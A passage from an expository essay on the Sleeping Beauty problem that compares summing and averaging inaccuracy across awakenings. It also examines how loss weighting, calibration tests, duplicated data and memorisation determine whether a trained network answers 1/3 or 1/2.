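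Some common methods let the correlation affect the estimate because they choose weights for precision. When twins' outcomes agree closely, these methods count a pair as little more than one infant. The two Tails awakenings always agree, so the same weighting would count them as one and give 1/2. But statisticians advise against these methods when cluster size is informative, so this is not a good argument for halfing. In simulations in *Estimating Marginal Odds Ratios for Cluster Randomized Trials*, a widely used method gave odds ratios of 0.92 to 0.93, which matched neither the true values by individual (0.84 to 0.85) nor those by cluster (0.89 to 0.90).

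### Duplicated items in a calibration test

Anyone who tests a model's calibration must also choose whether to count by awakening or by episode. A common measure, the expected calibration error, is the average distance between a forecast and the frequency of the outcome among cases with that forecast. If the test items come from the 100 episodes, a model that always answers 1/3 has an error of 0 when the test file has one row per awakening and 0.167 when it has one row per episode. For a model that always answers 1/2, the two values are swapped.

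Routine data cleaning can accidentally determine which count is used. A script that deletes repeated rows within each episode reduces the file from 150 rows to 100, which raises the frequency of Heads from 1/3 to 1/2. If the script compares rows across the whole file, and the rows contain only Beauty's input and the result of the toss, only two remain, one Heads and one Tails, so the frequency is also 1/2. If every row has its own timestamp, no two rows match, so the script deletes nothing and the frequency stays at 1/3. The thirder model gives the same answers in all three cases but passes the calibration test only in the last.

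Duplicating rows does not distort the calibration score when the number of copies is unrelated to the outcome. For example, copying every row ten times leaves all the frequencies unchanged, although an analyst who treated the copies as independent would report error bars that were too narrow.

Ordinary tests of language models also contain related items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) lists reading tests such as SQuAD and DROP, which ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM, which repeats the same questions in many languages. It recommends standard errors that account for these clusters, which corrects the error bars but does not determine whether to count calibration by item or by cluster. If every MGSM question appears in the same number of languages, counting by item and by original question gives the same calibration score.

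A model's calibration on a reading test can depend on whether each question or each passage counts equally. In a test where half of the passages have one question each and the other half have nine, a model might answer 90% of the questions correctly on the one-question passages and 60% on the nine-question passages. Its accuracy would be 63% by question and 75% by passage. If it always stated 63% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated by question but underconfident by 12 percentage points by passage.

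Medical researchers face this problem when they test models that predict patients' outcomes. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) cites an analysis in which 64% of such models developed after 2000 used data from several centres. It proposes drawing a calibration curve for each centre as well as an overall curve, to show how much calibration varies between centres.

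The unit matters even more if developers use the test data to correct the model. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that modern machine learning models often need such a correction after training to produce calibrated probabilities. Suppose a developer trains a network on episode-averaged loss, so that it learns the halfer's answer of 1/2, and then fits a correction to test data with one row per awakening. The correction maps 1/2 to 1/3, so users receive the thirder's answer.

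## Which way of adding up inaccuracy is rational

Counting frequencies cannot settle Beauty's credence, because counting by awakening gives a different answer from counting by episode. Accuracy-first epistemologists use a more general standard, on which the rational credences are those with the best expected accuracy, where accuracy means closeness to the truth. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) takes as a premise that accuracy is the only fundamental source of value for credences. The method imitates decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains. It ranks plans for revising beliefs by their expected accuracy, just as decision theorists rank actions by their expected payoff.

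In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Schoenfield (2017) defines the accuracy that a person with credences p expects from a set of credences c as the sum of p(s)·A(c, s) over every possible state s. Here A(c, s) is the accuracy of c when s is the true state.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that under certain conditions conditionalisation is the only updating rule that maximises this quantity. A fair die illustrates why. Suppose you will learn whether the result is even or odd, and you must plan your credence that it is a six. Call the planned credence e after "even" and o after "odd". The expected Brier penalty is

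(1/6)(1 − e)² + (2/6)e² + (3/6)o²,

which is lowest at e = 1/3 and o = 0. These are the credences that conditionalisation gives. The general proof works in the same way. It groups the states by the evidence they would produce, and within each group a strictly proper measure favours the old credences, rescaled to add up to 1.

The result holds only under several conditions. A plan must give the same credences whenever the evidence is the same. Otherwise the best plan would be to believe whatever is true. Schoenfield adds that the possible pieces of evidence must exclude one another and cover every case, and that the agent must be certain that whatever she learns is true. Where these conditions fail, the best plan on learning P is to conditionalise on having learned P. The choice of plan must also not affect the state of the world.

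The standard calculation also assumes, as Schwarz notes, that every state has exactly one doxastic successor, or later state in which the update takes effect. Beauty's problem violates this assumption because her Sunday state has one successor if the coin lands Heads and two if it lands Tails, so someone has to decide how the two should count.

### Two permissible goals

Kierland and Monton hold that Beauty may either sum or average her inaccuracy. A Beauty who sums cares about the accuracy of all the opinions she will hold, and on Tails she holds two. A Beauty who averages cares only about the accuracy of her current opinion. She does not know which awakening this is, so she estimates that opinion's inaccuracy on Tails by averaging over both days. Kierland and Monton find no conclusive argument for either goal, and they suspect that careful people still disagree because their goals differ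 and that neither side has made a mistake.

Their reason for averaging is weaker than it looks. The expected Brier penalty of Beauty's present opinion p is

P(Heads)·(1 − p)² + P(Tails)·p²,

where the probabilities are those she should use now. Kierland and Monton put in the coin's objective chance, 1/2, and get 1/2 as the best credence. A thirder who also cares only about her present opinion would put in 1/3 and 2/3 and get 1/3. Caring only about the present opinion therefore doesn't lead to halfing unless one has already decided that the chance of the coin is the right weight on waking.

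Kierland and Monton think that only averaging is correct when God duplicates Beauty instead of waking her twice. In their view, an epistemic agent should try to get her own beliefs right, and should not make them less accurate to make other people's more accurate. They allow that she might have other reasons to do so. If Beauty and any duplicate will each suffer an amount of pain on Monday afternoon equal to their inaccuracy about the coin, a utilitarian Beauty who could choose her Monday credence in advance would choose 1/3, because that minimises the expected total pain. Kierland and Monton see this as an ordinary conflict between an ethical goal and an epistemic one.

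A more sceptical position is that there is no anthropic probability until someone chooses a rule for combining losses across copies of an observer. Normally, a person who gives an event a probability of 10% expects to see such events about one time in ten. If there may be several copies of her, "she" could refer to one copy, all of them or some weighted mixture. We can define her probability as the number that minimises a quadratic loss, but then we must say how to combine the copies' losses. Adding them gives the answer of the self-indication assumption (SIA), and averaging them gives that of the self-sampling assumption (SSA). On this view, it is a mistake to ask which is the real probability.

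This position goes further than Kierland and Monton's, since they think Beauty has an epistemic goal and can meet it well or badly. It suits a training program, because the developer chooses the rule. But it doesn't help a person choose between the rules, and it assumes that evidence alone can't support a self-locating claim to any particular degree. Halfers and thirders usually reject that assumption.

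### Schwarz's argument for averaging

Schwarz thinks that accuracy does favour one of the rules. The argument has four premises.

1. On Sunday night, Beauty should assess ways of revising her beliefs by the expected accuracy of the resulting beliefs, using her Sunday credences.
2. The right way to revise them does not depend on how the coin actually lands.
3. If the result of an update will take effect at several later times, whichever update she chooses, all of those times count equally.
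4. Heads and Tails keep their probabilities of 1/2 in the assessment, however many times the update takes effect.

It follows that H1 has a weight of 1/2 and T1 and T2 have 1/4 each, which are Lewis's credences on waking.

Schwarz uses the second premise to argue that Beauty must allow for a memory reset even when none is going to happen. Someone might object that she needs special rules only if the coin lands Tails, because after Heads nobody tampers with her memory, so she could follow the ordinary rule and be certain that it is Monday. Schwarz replies that if the right update could depend on the coin, the best one after Heads would also make her certain of Heads, and she would be right only by luck.

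The third premise is what Schwarz calls the doxastic fission rule. Schwarz supports it with a case in which Beauty knows from the start that the coin landed Tails. On Tuesday she will have the same beliefs about what day it is as she had on Monday. If she is certain both times that it is Monday, her Brier penalties are 0 and 1, for a total of 1. If she gives Monday a credence of 1/2 both times, they are 1/4 and 1/4, for a total of 1/2. Counting only Monday's penalty would make certainty look better, because it would leave out the penalty of 1 on Tuesday.

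A thirder can accept the premises so far. Summing also counts both Tails awakenings equally, but it gives each the full 1/2. The dispute is therefore about the fourth premise, which Schwarz defends with a story about teleportation.

### Fred's teleportation

Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. Tonight a machine will scan his body, destroy it and rebuild it on Monday. If a fair coin lands Tails, the machine will also build a second Fred on Tuesday. Every Fred will wake with the same beliefs. Averaging inaccuracy across the Freds leaves each one's credence in Tails at 1/2, while summing it raises that credence to 2/3.

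Schwarz finds the increase implausible because the same reasoning would apply to some interpretations of quantum mechanics, on which people constantly split into several successors. Under summing, someone who starts out undecided about such an interpretation should grow steadily more confident in it while learning nothing unexpected.

Kierland and Monton raise the same worry about a hypothesis on which every world splits into a billion duplicates each second. Suppose you begin with a credence of one in a trillion. A thirder would multiply the odds by a billion at each split, so your credence would be about one in a thousand after one second and about 0.999999 after two. Frank Arntzenius, a thirder about duplication, avoids this by giving the hypothesis a prior probability of exactly 0, which no evidence can raise. Kierland and Monton object that if God came to Earth and announced that the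 hypothesis was true, we would want to believe it more.

Schwarz also appeals to Reflection, the principle that your present credence in a claim about the world should equal the expected value of your future credence. If Fred sums, his credence in Tails is 1/2 on Sunday, and he knows it will be 2/3 when he wakes. Schwarz doubts that this could happen to an ideally rational person who knew he was rational.

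Reflection is less decisive if each Fred then learns which moon he is on. The table, an original calculation, shows credences in Heads after he learns this, where Schwarz's halfer conditions as Lewis's Beauty does.

| Rule | Fred on Monday | Fred on Tuesday | Expected average over all Freds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2/3 | 0 | (1/2)(2/3) + (1/2)(1/3) = 1/2 |
| Summing | 1/2 | 0 | (1/2)(1/2) + (1/2)(1/4) = 3/8 |

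Fred's credence in Heads before the journey is 1/2. Whether averaging or summing satisfies Reflection depends on what "your future credence" means. If it means the average over whichever Freds exist, averaging satisfies Reflection and summing violates it. The reverse holds if it means the credence of the Fred on Monday, who exists however the coin lands. So we have to decide how to count several successors before we can apply Reflection, which was supposed to help us decide that.

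Even if Fred should average, it may not follow that Beauty should. Kierland and Monton average inaccuracy for duplicated people but allow Beauty to sum, because both of her opinions are her own. Schwarz notes in a footnote that after Heads, no Fred exists on Tuesday, whereas Beauty exists and is asleep. Schwarz thinks that because of this difference, Fred's evidence on waking arguably supports Heads to degree 1/2, while Beauty's supports it only to degree 1/3. Fred's case therefore counts against always summing, but someone who follows the evidence can agree with Schwarz about Fred and still answer 1/3 for Beauty.

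Schwarz, in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, discusses Kenny Easwaran's question of what Beauty should believe on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. The question raises a further problem for comparing her to Fred. If she were like Fred, the "Monday" subject would have no successor after Tails, as if the machine had destroyed the Fred on Monday and moved only the one on Tuesday. Waking on Wednesday would then rule out T1 and raise her credence in Heads to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. Schwarz accepts 2/3 for Fred, who can say that he was lucky to survive if the coin landed Tails. Beauty cannot reasonably say this, and the intuitive answer for her is 1/2, so Schwarz concludes that the fission analogy has limits.

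### Does summing reward the creation of believers?

Schwarz's remaining objection resembles a well-known problem in population ethics, where a theory that adds up welfare can favour a huge population with barely tolerable lives. Suppose accuracy is 1 minus the Brier penalty, so that all scores lie between 0 and 1. Then 100 people who score 0.02 each have a total accuracy of 2, which is more than one person who scores 0.99. Summing would therefore imply that it is epistemically better to split into many people who are almost completely wrong.

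If accuracy is instead minus the penalty, no score is above 0, and one badly mistaken person with a score of −0.9 does better than 100 well-informed people with −0.01 each, whose total is −1. Summing therefore favours creating inaccurate believers when scores are positive and avoiding accurate ones when they are negative, while averaging favours neither. Schwarz adds that it would be odd if what is rational depended on whether scores are positive or negative.

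This objection does not affect the derivation of 1/3. Add a constant k to every score. Beauty has one awakening on Heads and two on Tails, so her expected total rises by

(1/2)·k + (1/2)·2k = 1.5k.

The increase is the same whatever credence she adopts, so the best credence is still 1/3. In general, the total rises by k times the expected number of awakenings. If the environment fixes that number, k doesn't affect which credence is best. Schwarz's troubling comparisons are between outcomes with different numbers of believers, and Beauty can never choose between such outcomes. The fission rule covers only cases where the agent's choice of update doesn't affect when the update takes effect.

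A defender of summing can therefore treat it as a rule for choosing credences, not as a theory of how many believers there should be. Someone who thinks one measure must serve both purposes will reject this reply, but accuracy-first epistemology does not obviously need that extra assumption.

The reply fails when the credence itself affects how often Beauty wakes. Suppose that after Tails the researchers read her credence in Heads, p, from a brain scan on Monday and wake her on Tuesday with probability 1 − p. Her expected summed Brier penalty is

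0.5(1 − p)² + 0.5(2 − p)p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.42. If accuracy is 1 minus the penalty, every awakening also earns one point. A lower p brings more awakenings, and the best credence falls to 0.18. At two points per awakening it reaches 0, so Beauty should be certain of Tails just to be awake more often. Under averaging, the Tails penalty is p² whether she wakes once or twice, and the best credence is 1/2 on every scale. Schwarz's objection has real force here, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary and the answer depends on it. (These figures are an original calculation.)

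The same distinction holds in training. If the data fix the number of predictions, a constant added to each loss has zero gradient, so it does not affect the training updates. But if a model's own outputs determine when an episode ends, a constant reward per step can change what the model learns.

Averaging does not solve every problem of this kind. Schwarz mentions "epistemic bribes", in which a false belief now would protect many true ones later. Suppose you will lose all your geographical knowledge tonight unless you become confident that the moon is made of cheese. Anyone who assesses an update by its effect on all their later beliefs has a reason to take the bribe, whether they sum or average the inaccuracy of those beliefs.

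Another worry about summing does not involve a constant. In the earlier example, a coin decides whether you die soon after waking tomorrow or live for another 10,000 days. If you will also forget that the coin ever threatened your life, your credence about it will stay the same for as long as you live. Summing over your whole life then gives a best credence of 1/10,001 in the outcome that kills you, which Schwarz also finds implausible. Changing the scale makes no difference, because the coin fixes the number of days.

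### The evidence on waking

Most arguments for 1/3 are about how strongly Beauty's evidence supports Heads when she wakes, and do not mention accuracy. Schwarz agrees that her evidence supports Heads to degree 1/3. What she knows about the experiment equally supports the four combinations of Heads or Tails with Monday or Tuesday. Being awake rules out the combination of Heads and Tuesday. The other three remain equally probable, and only one of them includes Heads. Schwarz also accepts a version of Elga's argument that is restated in terms of what the evidence supports and also gives 1/3.

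Schwarz nonetheless concludes that Beauty should believe Heads to degree 1/2, because rational belief need not match present evidence. Even under ordinary conditionalisation, a person's new credences depend on her earlier ones, whether or not she still has the evidence for them. Schwarz therefore thinks the two sides disagree because halfers ask how Beauty's Sunday beliefs should change, while thirders ask what her Monday evidence supports, and these questions have different answers.

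In a variant that Dorr devised, researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but if it lands Heads, her memory of Monday returns one minute after she wakes on Tuesday. At first she gives each of the four combinations of coin result and day a credence of 1/4. When a minute passes and no memory returns, she can rule out the combination of Heads and Tuesday, and her credence in Heads falls to 1/3. Schwarz accepts 1/3 in variants of this kind but not in the original problem, even though Beauty's evidence about the coin is equivalent. For Schwarz, the difference is that her Sunday plan takes effect twice on either outcome in the variant, but in the original it takes effect twice only if the coin lands Tails.

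Ackermans presses this point with the case of the dreaming Beauty, whose credence falls to 1/3 when the researchers wake her. A Beauty who does not dream can work out what she would have believed if she had dreamed. Ackermans asks why she should not adopt those credences if they are better. Schwarz can reply that a different plan is best in each situation, but anyone who thinks that the same evidence always permits the same credences will reject this reply.

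Schwarz argues against that principle at length. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, describes a gamble with a coin that has a 99% chance of landing Heads. On Heads, you go to sleep and wake in one of 100 rooms, while a machine turns your friend Pedro into 99 copies, who wake in the others. On Tails, Pedro wakes in one room and 99 copies of you wake in the rest. You wake and notice that you are not Pedro. A randomly chosen occupant has a 1% chance of not being a Pedro on Heads and a 99% chance on Tails. Your evidence therefore supports Heads to degree

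(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 1/2.

Schwarz holds that you should stay at 0.99, since you have learned nothing that you would have regarded beforehand as relevant to the coin. One argument for this is that moving to 1/2 would reduce your expected accuracy, which is true only if we average over the copies. The table gives the expected Brier penalties, calculated for this report.

| Credence in Heads | Averaged over your copies | Summed over your copies |
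|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.970 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.495 |

If we sum, moving to 1/2 nearly halves the penalty. The accuracy argument therefore can't persuade someone who sums, although Schwarz's other reasons for keeping earlier beliefs don't depend on whether we sum or average.

Ackermans also argues directly for summing, starting from Schwarz's own first premise. On Sunday, Beauty is as likely to reach H1 as to reach T1 and T2, and she will spend the same amount of time in each. If she wants her future beliefs to be accurate, she seems to have no reason to discount her accuracy on Monday just because there will also be a Tuesday. Kierland and Monton's reason for averaging is that she cares only about her present opinion, but this doesn't apply on Sunday, when all of these opinions are in the future.

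This seems to be the strongest reply to Schwarz. It shows that averaging needs its own defence, but it doesn't prove that summing is right, because Schwarz can answer that summing gives Tails more influence on the plan than its probability warrants. Schwarz's version also makes Beauty's waking credence depend on what she will remember on Wednesday. Ackermans's repair removes that dependence but doesn't explain why the two awakenings should share one weight.

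### Scores and theories of choice

Another argument connects the choice of measure to theories of rational action. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it brings about, while evidential decision theory also considers what the act is a sign of. Beauty's credence on one day does not cause her credence on the other, so a causal decision theorist should count each awakening's inaccuracy separately and in full. But her credence on one day is a sure sign of her credence on the other, so for an evidential decision theorist, adopting a credence in effect means adopting it at every awakening. Counting each awakening in full would then give too much weight to the outcome with more awakenings.

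Some philosophers conclude that causal decision theorists should sum inaccuracy and be thirders, while evidential decision theorists should average it and be halfers. They admit that this mixes practical and epistemic rationality, but they think all arguments from scoring rules do so, because each assumes something about the best means to accuracy.

We can check the argument by treating Beauty's credence as a number she chooses when she wakes. The table, another original calculation, shows which number has the lowest expected penalty, given the credence she starts with. For example, a causal reasoner who starts at 1/2 and faces averaged penalties weights the Heads penalty by 1/2. She weights the Tails penalty for her current awakening by only 1/4, because averaging halves it, so she does best to choose 2/3.

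| Starting credence in Heads | Theory of choice | Best number if penalties are summed | Best number if penalties are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Causal | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | Evidential | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | Causal | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | Evidential | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A causal reasoner keeps her starting credence when penalties are summed, and an evidential reasoner keeps hers when they are averaged. This supports the proposed match between theories of choice and measures of inaccuracy. But the match holds whether the reasoner starts at 1/3 or 1/2, so it doesn't settle which is right. To derive 1/3 from summing, she has to evaluate her waking credence with her Sunday probabilities, as Schwarz does. A thirder who trusts her evidence on waking has no obvious reason to do that, even though the result would support her view.

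### What training causes and what a thinker ought to believe

*Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* concedes that results about summing and averaging do not solve the problem alone, and the same is true of training. Summed loss moves a network to 1/3 whether or not Schwarz's fourth premise is true, and a developer who weights losses by the length of a vector gets 0.414, which matches no well-known position. When a network converges to one of these numbers, we learn how its developer weighted the losses, but we gain no new reason to think the number is rational.

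The two questions also involve different probabilities. Greaves and Wallace evaluate a plan by the agent's own earlier credences, while training evaluates a network by the frequencies in the training data. If 90% of the training episodes are Heads, summed loss favours a credence of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, even if the network will later forecast a fair coin. Someone who knew the coin was fair would have good reason to reject that number, but training would still move the network towards it.

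Schwarz's view of rationality is the closest to the developer's position. Schwarz suggests that we naturally read epistemic norms as partial construction manuals for ideal agents, and treats conditionalisation as a constraint on how beliefs change, not as advice to someone wondering what to believe. A developer who wanted to build a rational Beauty could use the argument this way and average the losses, provided the argument is sound and episodes contain no other scored steps. But a developer's choice of loss does not show which norm is correct.

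In Kierland and Monton's example of pain, Beauty has an ethical reason to arrange for her Monday credence to be 1/3, because that reduces the total pain. They still think that her evidence about the world gives her no epistemic reason to have that credence. Similarly, a summed loss is lowest when the answer is 1/3, which is enough to explain why a network would give that answer.

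## What calibration, loss weights and repeated data do in trained networks

A summed loss explains an answer of 1/3 only if training gets close to the lowest possible loss. Training may stop before then, and some models cannot represent the best forecast. Research on calibration, loss weights and duplicated text gives some idea of how close networks come.

### When a low loss implies calibration

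Minimising a strictly proper loss does not always produce a calibrated model. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with one input x and two equally common labels. For cases labelled 0, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and for cases labelled 1, it is spread evenly between −1 and 3. Both labels are equally likely when x is between −1 and 1, so the right forecast there is 1/2. Logistic regression makes the log-odds a straight-line function of x, so its forecast cannot stay at 1/2 across that range and also move towards 0 and 1 outside it. By an original calculation, the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1.45, which gives a forecast of 0.67 at x = 0.5 and 0.81 just below x = 1. Logistic regression can also represent a constant forecast of 1/2, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher log loss.

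A trained predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no fixed rule for adjusting its forecasts would lower its expected loss. Such a rule replaces each forecast with another, for example 0.7 with 0.6, and depends only on the forecast, not on the input. If the predictor is miscalibrated, replacing each forecast with the frequency of the outcome among cases with that forecast lowers the loss.

Real networks are only approximately calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues prove a version with margins. They allow only smooth rules, which shift similar forecasts by similar amounts. Let g be the largest reduction in expected Brier loss that a smooth rule can achieve, and let c be a measure of calibration error that equals zero only for a perfectly calibrated predictor. Then

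c² ≤ g ≤ 2c.

A similar result holds for log loss, with the adjustment applied to the log-odds.

If Beauty's network always gives the same forecast, c is the distance between that forecast and the frequency of Heads. When the loss counts every awakening, that frequency is 1/3, so a network that answers 1/2 has c = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Changing the answer to 1/3 lowers the Brier loss per awakening from 1/4 to 2/9, a reduction of 1/36, which is c². Changing the answer from 0.35 to 1/3 lowers it by only about 0.0003, so training corrects large errors in a credence much more strongly than small ones.

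The theorem applies to whatever distribution the loss averages over, so it covers counting by awakening under summed loss and counting by episode under episode-averaged loss. But it has an important gap, because a network trained on summed loss can be well calibrated on a broad test and still give a credence of 1/2 on waking. Suppose that for each of Beauty's awakenings, the training data contain 999 ordinary coin tosses for which 1/2 is the right forecast. A network that answers 1/2 to everything is off by less than 0.0002 overall, because Heads occurs in 49.98% of cases. Adjusting its outputs cannot help much, because Beauty's question gets the same output as the others and any adjustment changes them all alike. Testing Beauty's credence requires measuring the network's forecasts on Beauty's input alone.

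Błasiok and colleagues offer three mechanisms, which they present as partly informal, that could lead a network to satisfy the condition. A few extra layers could carry out a smooth adjustment, so developers would presumably add them if that still lowered the test loss. Gradient steps may also find such adjustments, since they are simple. And if training in effect minimises the loss plus a penalty for complexity, then a network for which the adjustment would add at most λ to the penalty has g ≤ λ, and therefore c ≤ √λ. This last guarantee is loose, since λ = 0.01 allows an error of 0.1, which is more than the difference between 1/3 and the 5/12 that batches of two episodes produce.

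The condition concerns loss on new cases, but training lowers loss on the training data. This difference may explain why image classifiers of the 2010s were often badly overconfident even though their developers used a proper loss. The classifiers were trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fitted every image, and by then the training loss was a poor guide to the loss on new images. Later models are trained on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal.

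### Measurements on language models

The most extensive recent test supports this account for base models, which have only learned to predict text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

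The researchers measured each model's confidence from its answers instead of asking the model to state it. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group. If a model is calibrated, its most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where 70% of its samples agree.

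Nearly all the base models passed this test when they had to answer immediately, whether in a word or in a full sentence. Size made no visible difference, even below a billion parameters. Earlier studies found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with size, so the result may depend on how one measures confidence.

Later training often destroyed the calibration. Chat models trained further on instructions and preferences were typically overconfident. One comparison followed a single model, Mistral-7B, through two further stages, which isolates the cause fairly well. After training on example conversations with cross-entropy loss, the model was still reasonably calibrated. It became significantly miscalibrated after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models preferred. The preference objective, unlike cross-entropy,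 is not a proper loss for the answers.

Even base models were also poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems when they reasoned in writing before answering. They became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only modestly more frequent than the scattered wrong answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the pattern with the same theory of adjustments. To lower its confidence in "Paris" from 70% to 60%, a language model has to change the probability of its first word, before it has written the answer. It can do this only if it can already predict how its own answers would be distributed. They tested this by training small add-ons for Qwen models to output that distribution directly from the question. The underlying models tended to be well calibrated where the add-on learned this easily, but not on problems that need long reasoning.

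Beauty's question is an easy case by this standard. The answer is one word, so the probability the network gives it is the network's credence, and the network can answer without reasoning. If a developer trains on Beauty's episodes with cross-entropy loss, both the theory and these measurements suggest that the credence will converge to the predicted number. Later preference training could change it. If that training made the network overconfident, a credence of 1/3 would move towards 0, so a developer should measure the credence before and after that stage.

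The measurements do not settle Beauty's case. The theory requires the loss to be nearly optimal on each test set separately, which Nakkiran and colleagues consider plausible when the test set resembles a reasonably large part of the training data. A few hundred episodes of Beauty's experiment among trillions of words would be too small a part.

### Weights that fade and weights that last

A well-known finding seems to threaten the whole derivation. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted the loss on the two classes at ratios from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most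 of the weights.

The networks agreed on individual images as well as in their totals. On average, 82% of the 17 models with different loss weights agreed about a given test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same loss weights but different random starting values. Changing the loss weights therefore affected agreement no more than changing the random start did. BERT, a language model, behaved the same way on pairs of sentences that might be paraphrases, but the most extreme weights lost their influence only after more than 100 passes through the training data, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

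Averaging within episodes could still produce a halfer, because the reason the weights fade in image classifiers does not apply to Beauty. Each photograph appears with one label, and a large network can fit all of them. For a dog photograph with weight w, the log loss is −w·ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to "dog". This loss approaches zero as q approaches 1, whatever w is. The network can therefore drive every loss towards zero at once, without fitting one photograph at the expense of another, so the weights do not affect the final fit.

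Byrd and Lipton based their hypothesis on earlier theory about simple linear models. Once such a model separates the two classes, it can keep lowering the log loss by scaling up its parameters. The examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss, and the boundary settles as far from them as possible, so its final position depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later analyzed the effect formally for deep networks.

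Beauty's input comes with both labels. In 100 episodes, the same input is followed by Heads 50 times and by Tails 100 times, and no function can fit both. The summed log loss can't fall below 95.5, however large the network is. If the program multiplies the Heads losses by w, the best credence is

w/(w + 2),

and it stays there for as long as training continues. Over the range of weights that left the cat and dog classifiers unchanged, Beauty's credence in Heads would run from 0.002 to 0.992. Halving the Tails losses has the same effect as w = 2, which gives 1/2.

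Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of the training images, and the loss weights still had little effect. A flipped label contradicts what similar photographs suggest, but each photograph still has only one label in the training set, so the network could memorise it. For conflicting labels to make the weights matter, the conflict has to occur at inputs the network cannot tell apart.

Another of their results fits this explanation. Removing examples of one class changed the networks' predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change. Removing photographs of cats takes away information about what cats look like, but removing one of Beauty's two identical Tails awakenings takes away none. In her case, dropping examples therefore has the same effect as lowering their weight, apart from random variation.

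Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises the squares of the parameters, restored some of the effect of loss weights, but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. With Beauty's coin, an L2 penalty can also bias the answer. Suppose the network has one parameter, its log-odds z, and the program adds λz²/2 to each episode's summed log loss. The penalty pulls z towards 0, which is a credence of 1/2. By an original calculation, the best credence rises from 0.333 without the penalty to 0.334 at λ = 0.001 and 0.369 at λ = 0.1. Under episode-averaged loss, it stays at 1/2 for any λ. Strong L2 regularisation could therefore make a thirder look partly like a halfer.

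Large language models fall between the two extremes, since they rarely fit all their training text, and loss weights do affect them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics losses, with the text unchanged, raised the model's score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 27.67 to 38.59. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27. Larger weights improved mathematics further but eventually made the model lose some knowledge.

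The weights in this experiment depend on whether a text is mathematical, which is evident from the input. Such weights leave the best forecast unchanged in a sufficiently flexible network. They helped here because the model was still learning and had limited capacity, so the experiment does not confirm the Sleeping Beauty result. It does show that weights keep their influence in realistic language-model training, where a model cannot reach Byrd and Lipton's perfect fit. None of these results includes a comparable measurement for a weight that depends on something hidden, such as the length of an episode. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting for models with too few parameters to fit their data, which is closer to Beauty's situation, though Beauty lacks information rather than capacity.

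### Memorising single awakenings

The argument that no network can fit Beauty's data fails when the inputs differ. If each awakening's input includes a random case number, every input has exactly one label. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) analyses a training set of this kind, in which each possible input appears once with a randomly drawn label. A network that minimises cross-entropy on this set memorises each label and predicts it with complete confidence, so its calibration error equals its error rate.

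A small model, calculated for this report, shows the stages by which a network goes from 1/3 to certainty. There are 100 episodes and 150 awakenings. The network's log-odds for Heads at awakening i are b + u_i, where b is shared by all awakenings and u_i applies only to awakening i, as if the network had a separate parameter for each case number. All the parameters start at zero, and the program updates them in many small steps, each using the whole dataset.

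At the first step under summed log loss, 50 Heads awakenings each push b up by 0.5 and 100 Tails awakenings each push it down by 0.5, for a net downward push of 25. Each u_i receives a push of only 0.5, so b moves faster and soon reaches −0.69, a credence of 1/3 in Heads. The pushes on b then cancel, but each Heads awakening still pushes its own private parameter u_i up by 2/3, and each Tails awakening pushes its own down by 1/3.

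Over many passes, the private parameters grow until the network predicts every training awakening correctly, while b keeps falling. The private parameters for Heads awakenings grow about twice as fast, so fitting those awakenings depends less on b, and the Tails awakenings come to dominate the updates to b. A new awakening has a case number that wasn't in the training data, so its forecast depends on b alone.

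| Stage of training | Credence in Heads on a new input, summed | Credence in Heads on a new input, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| b has settled, little memorised | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| About 99% confident and right on training inputs | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Limit of endless training | 0 | 0 |

Both rules lead to the same limit, as Byrd and Lipton's result would suggest, and it is neither 1/3 nor 1/2. A real network would not separate shared from private parameters so neatly, so the numbers in the second row are only illustrative. The order of events probably holds more generally.

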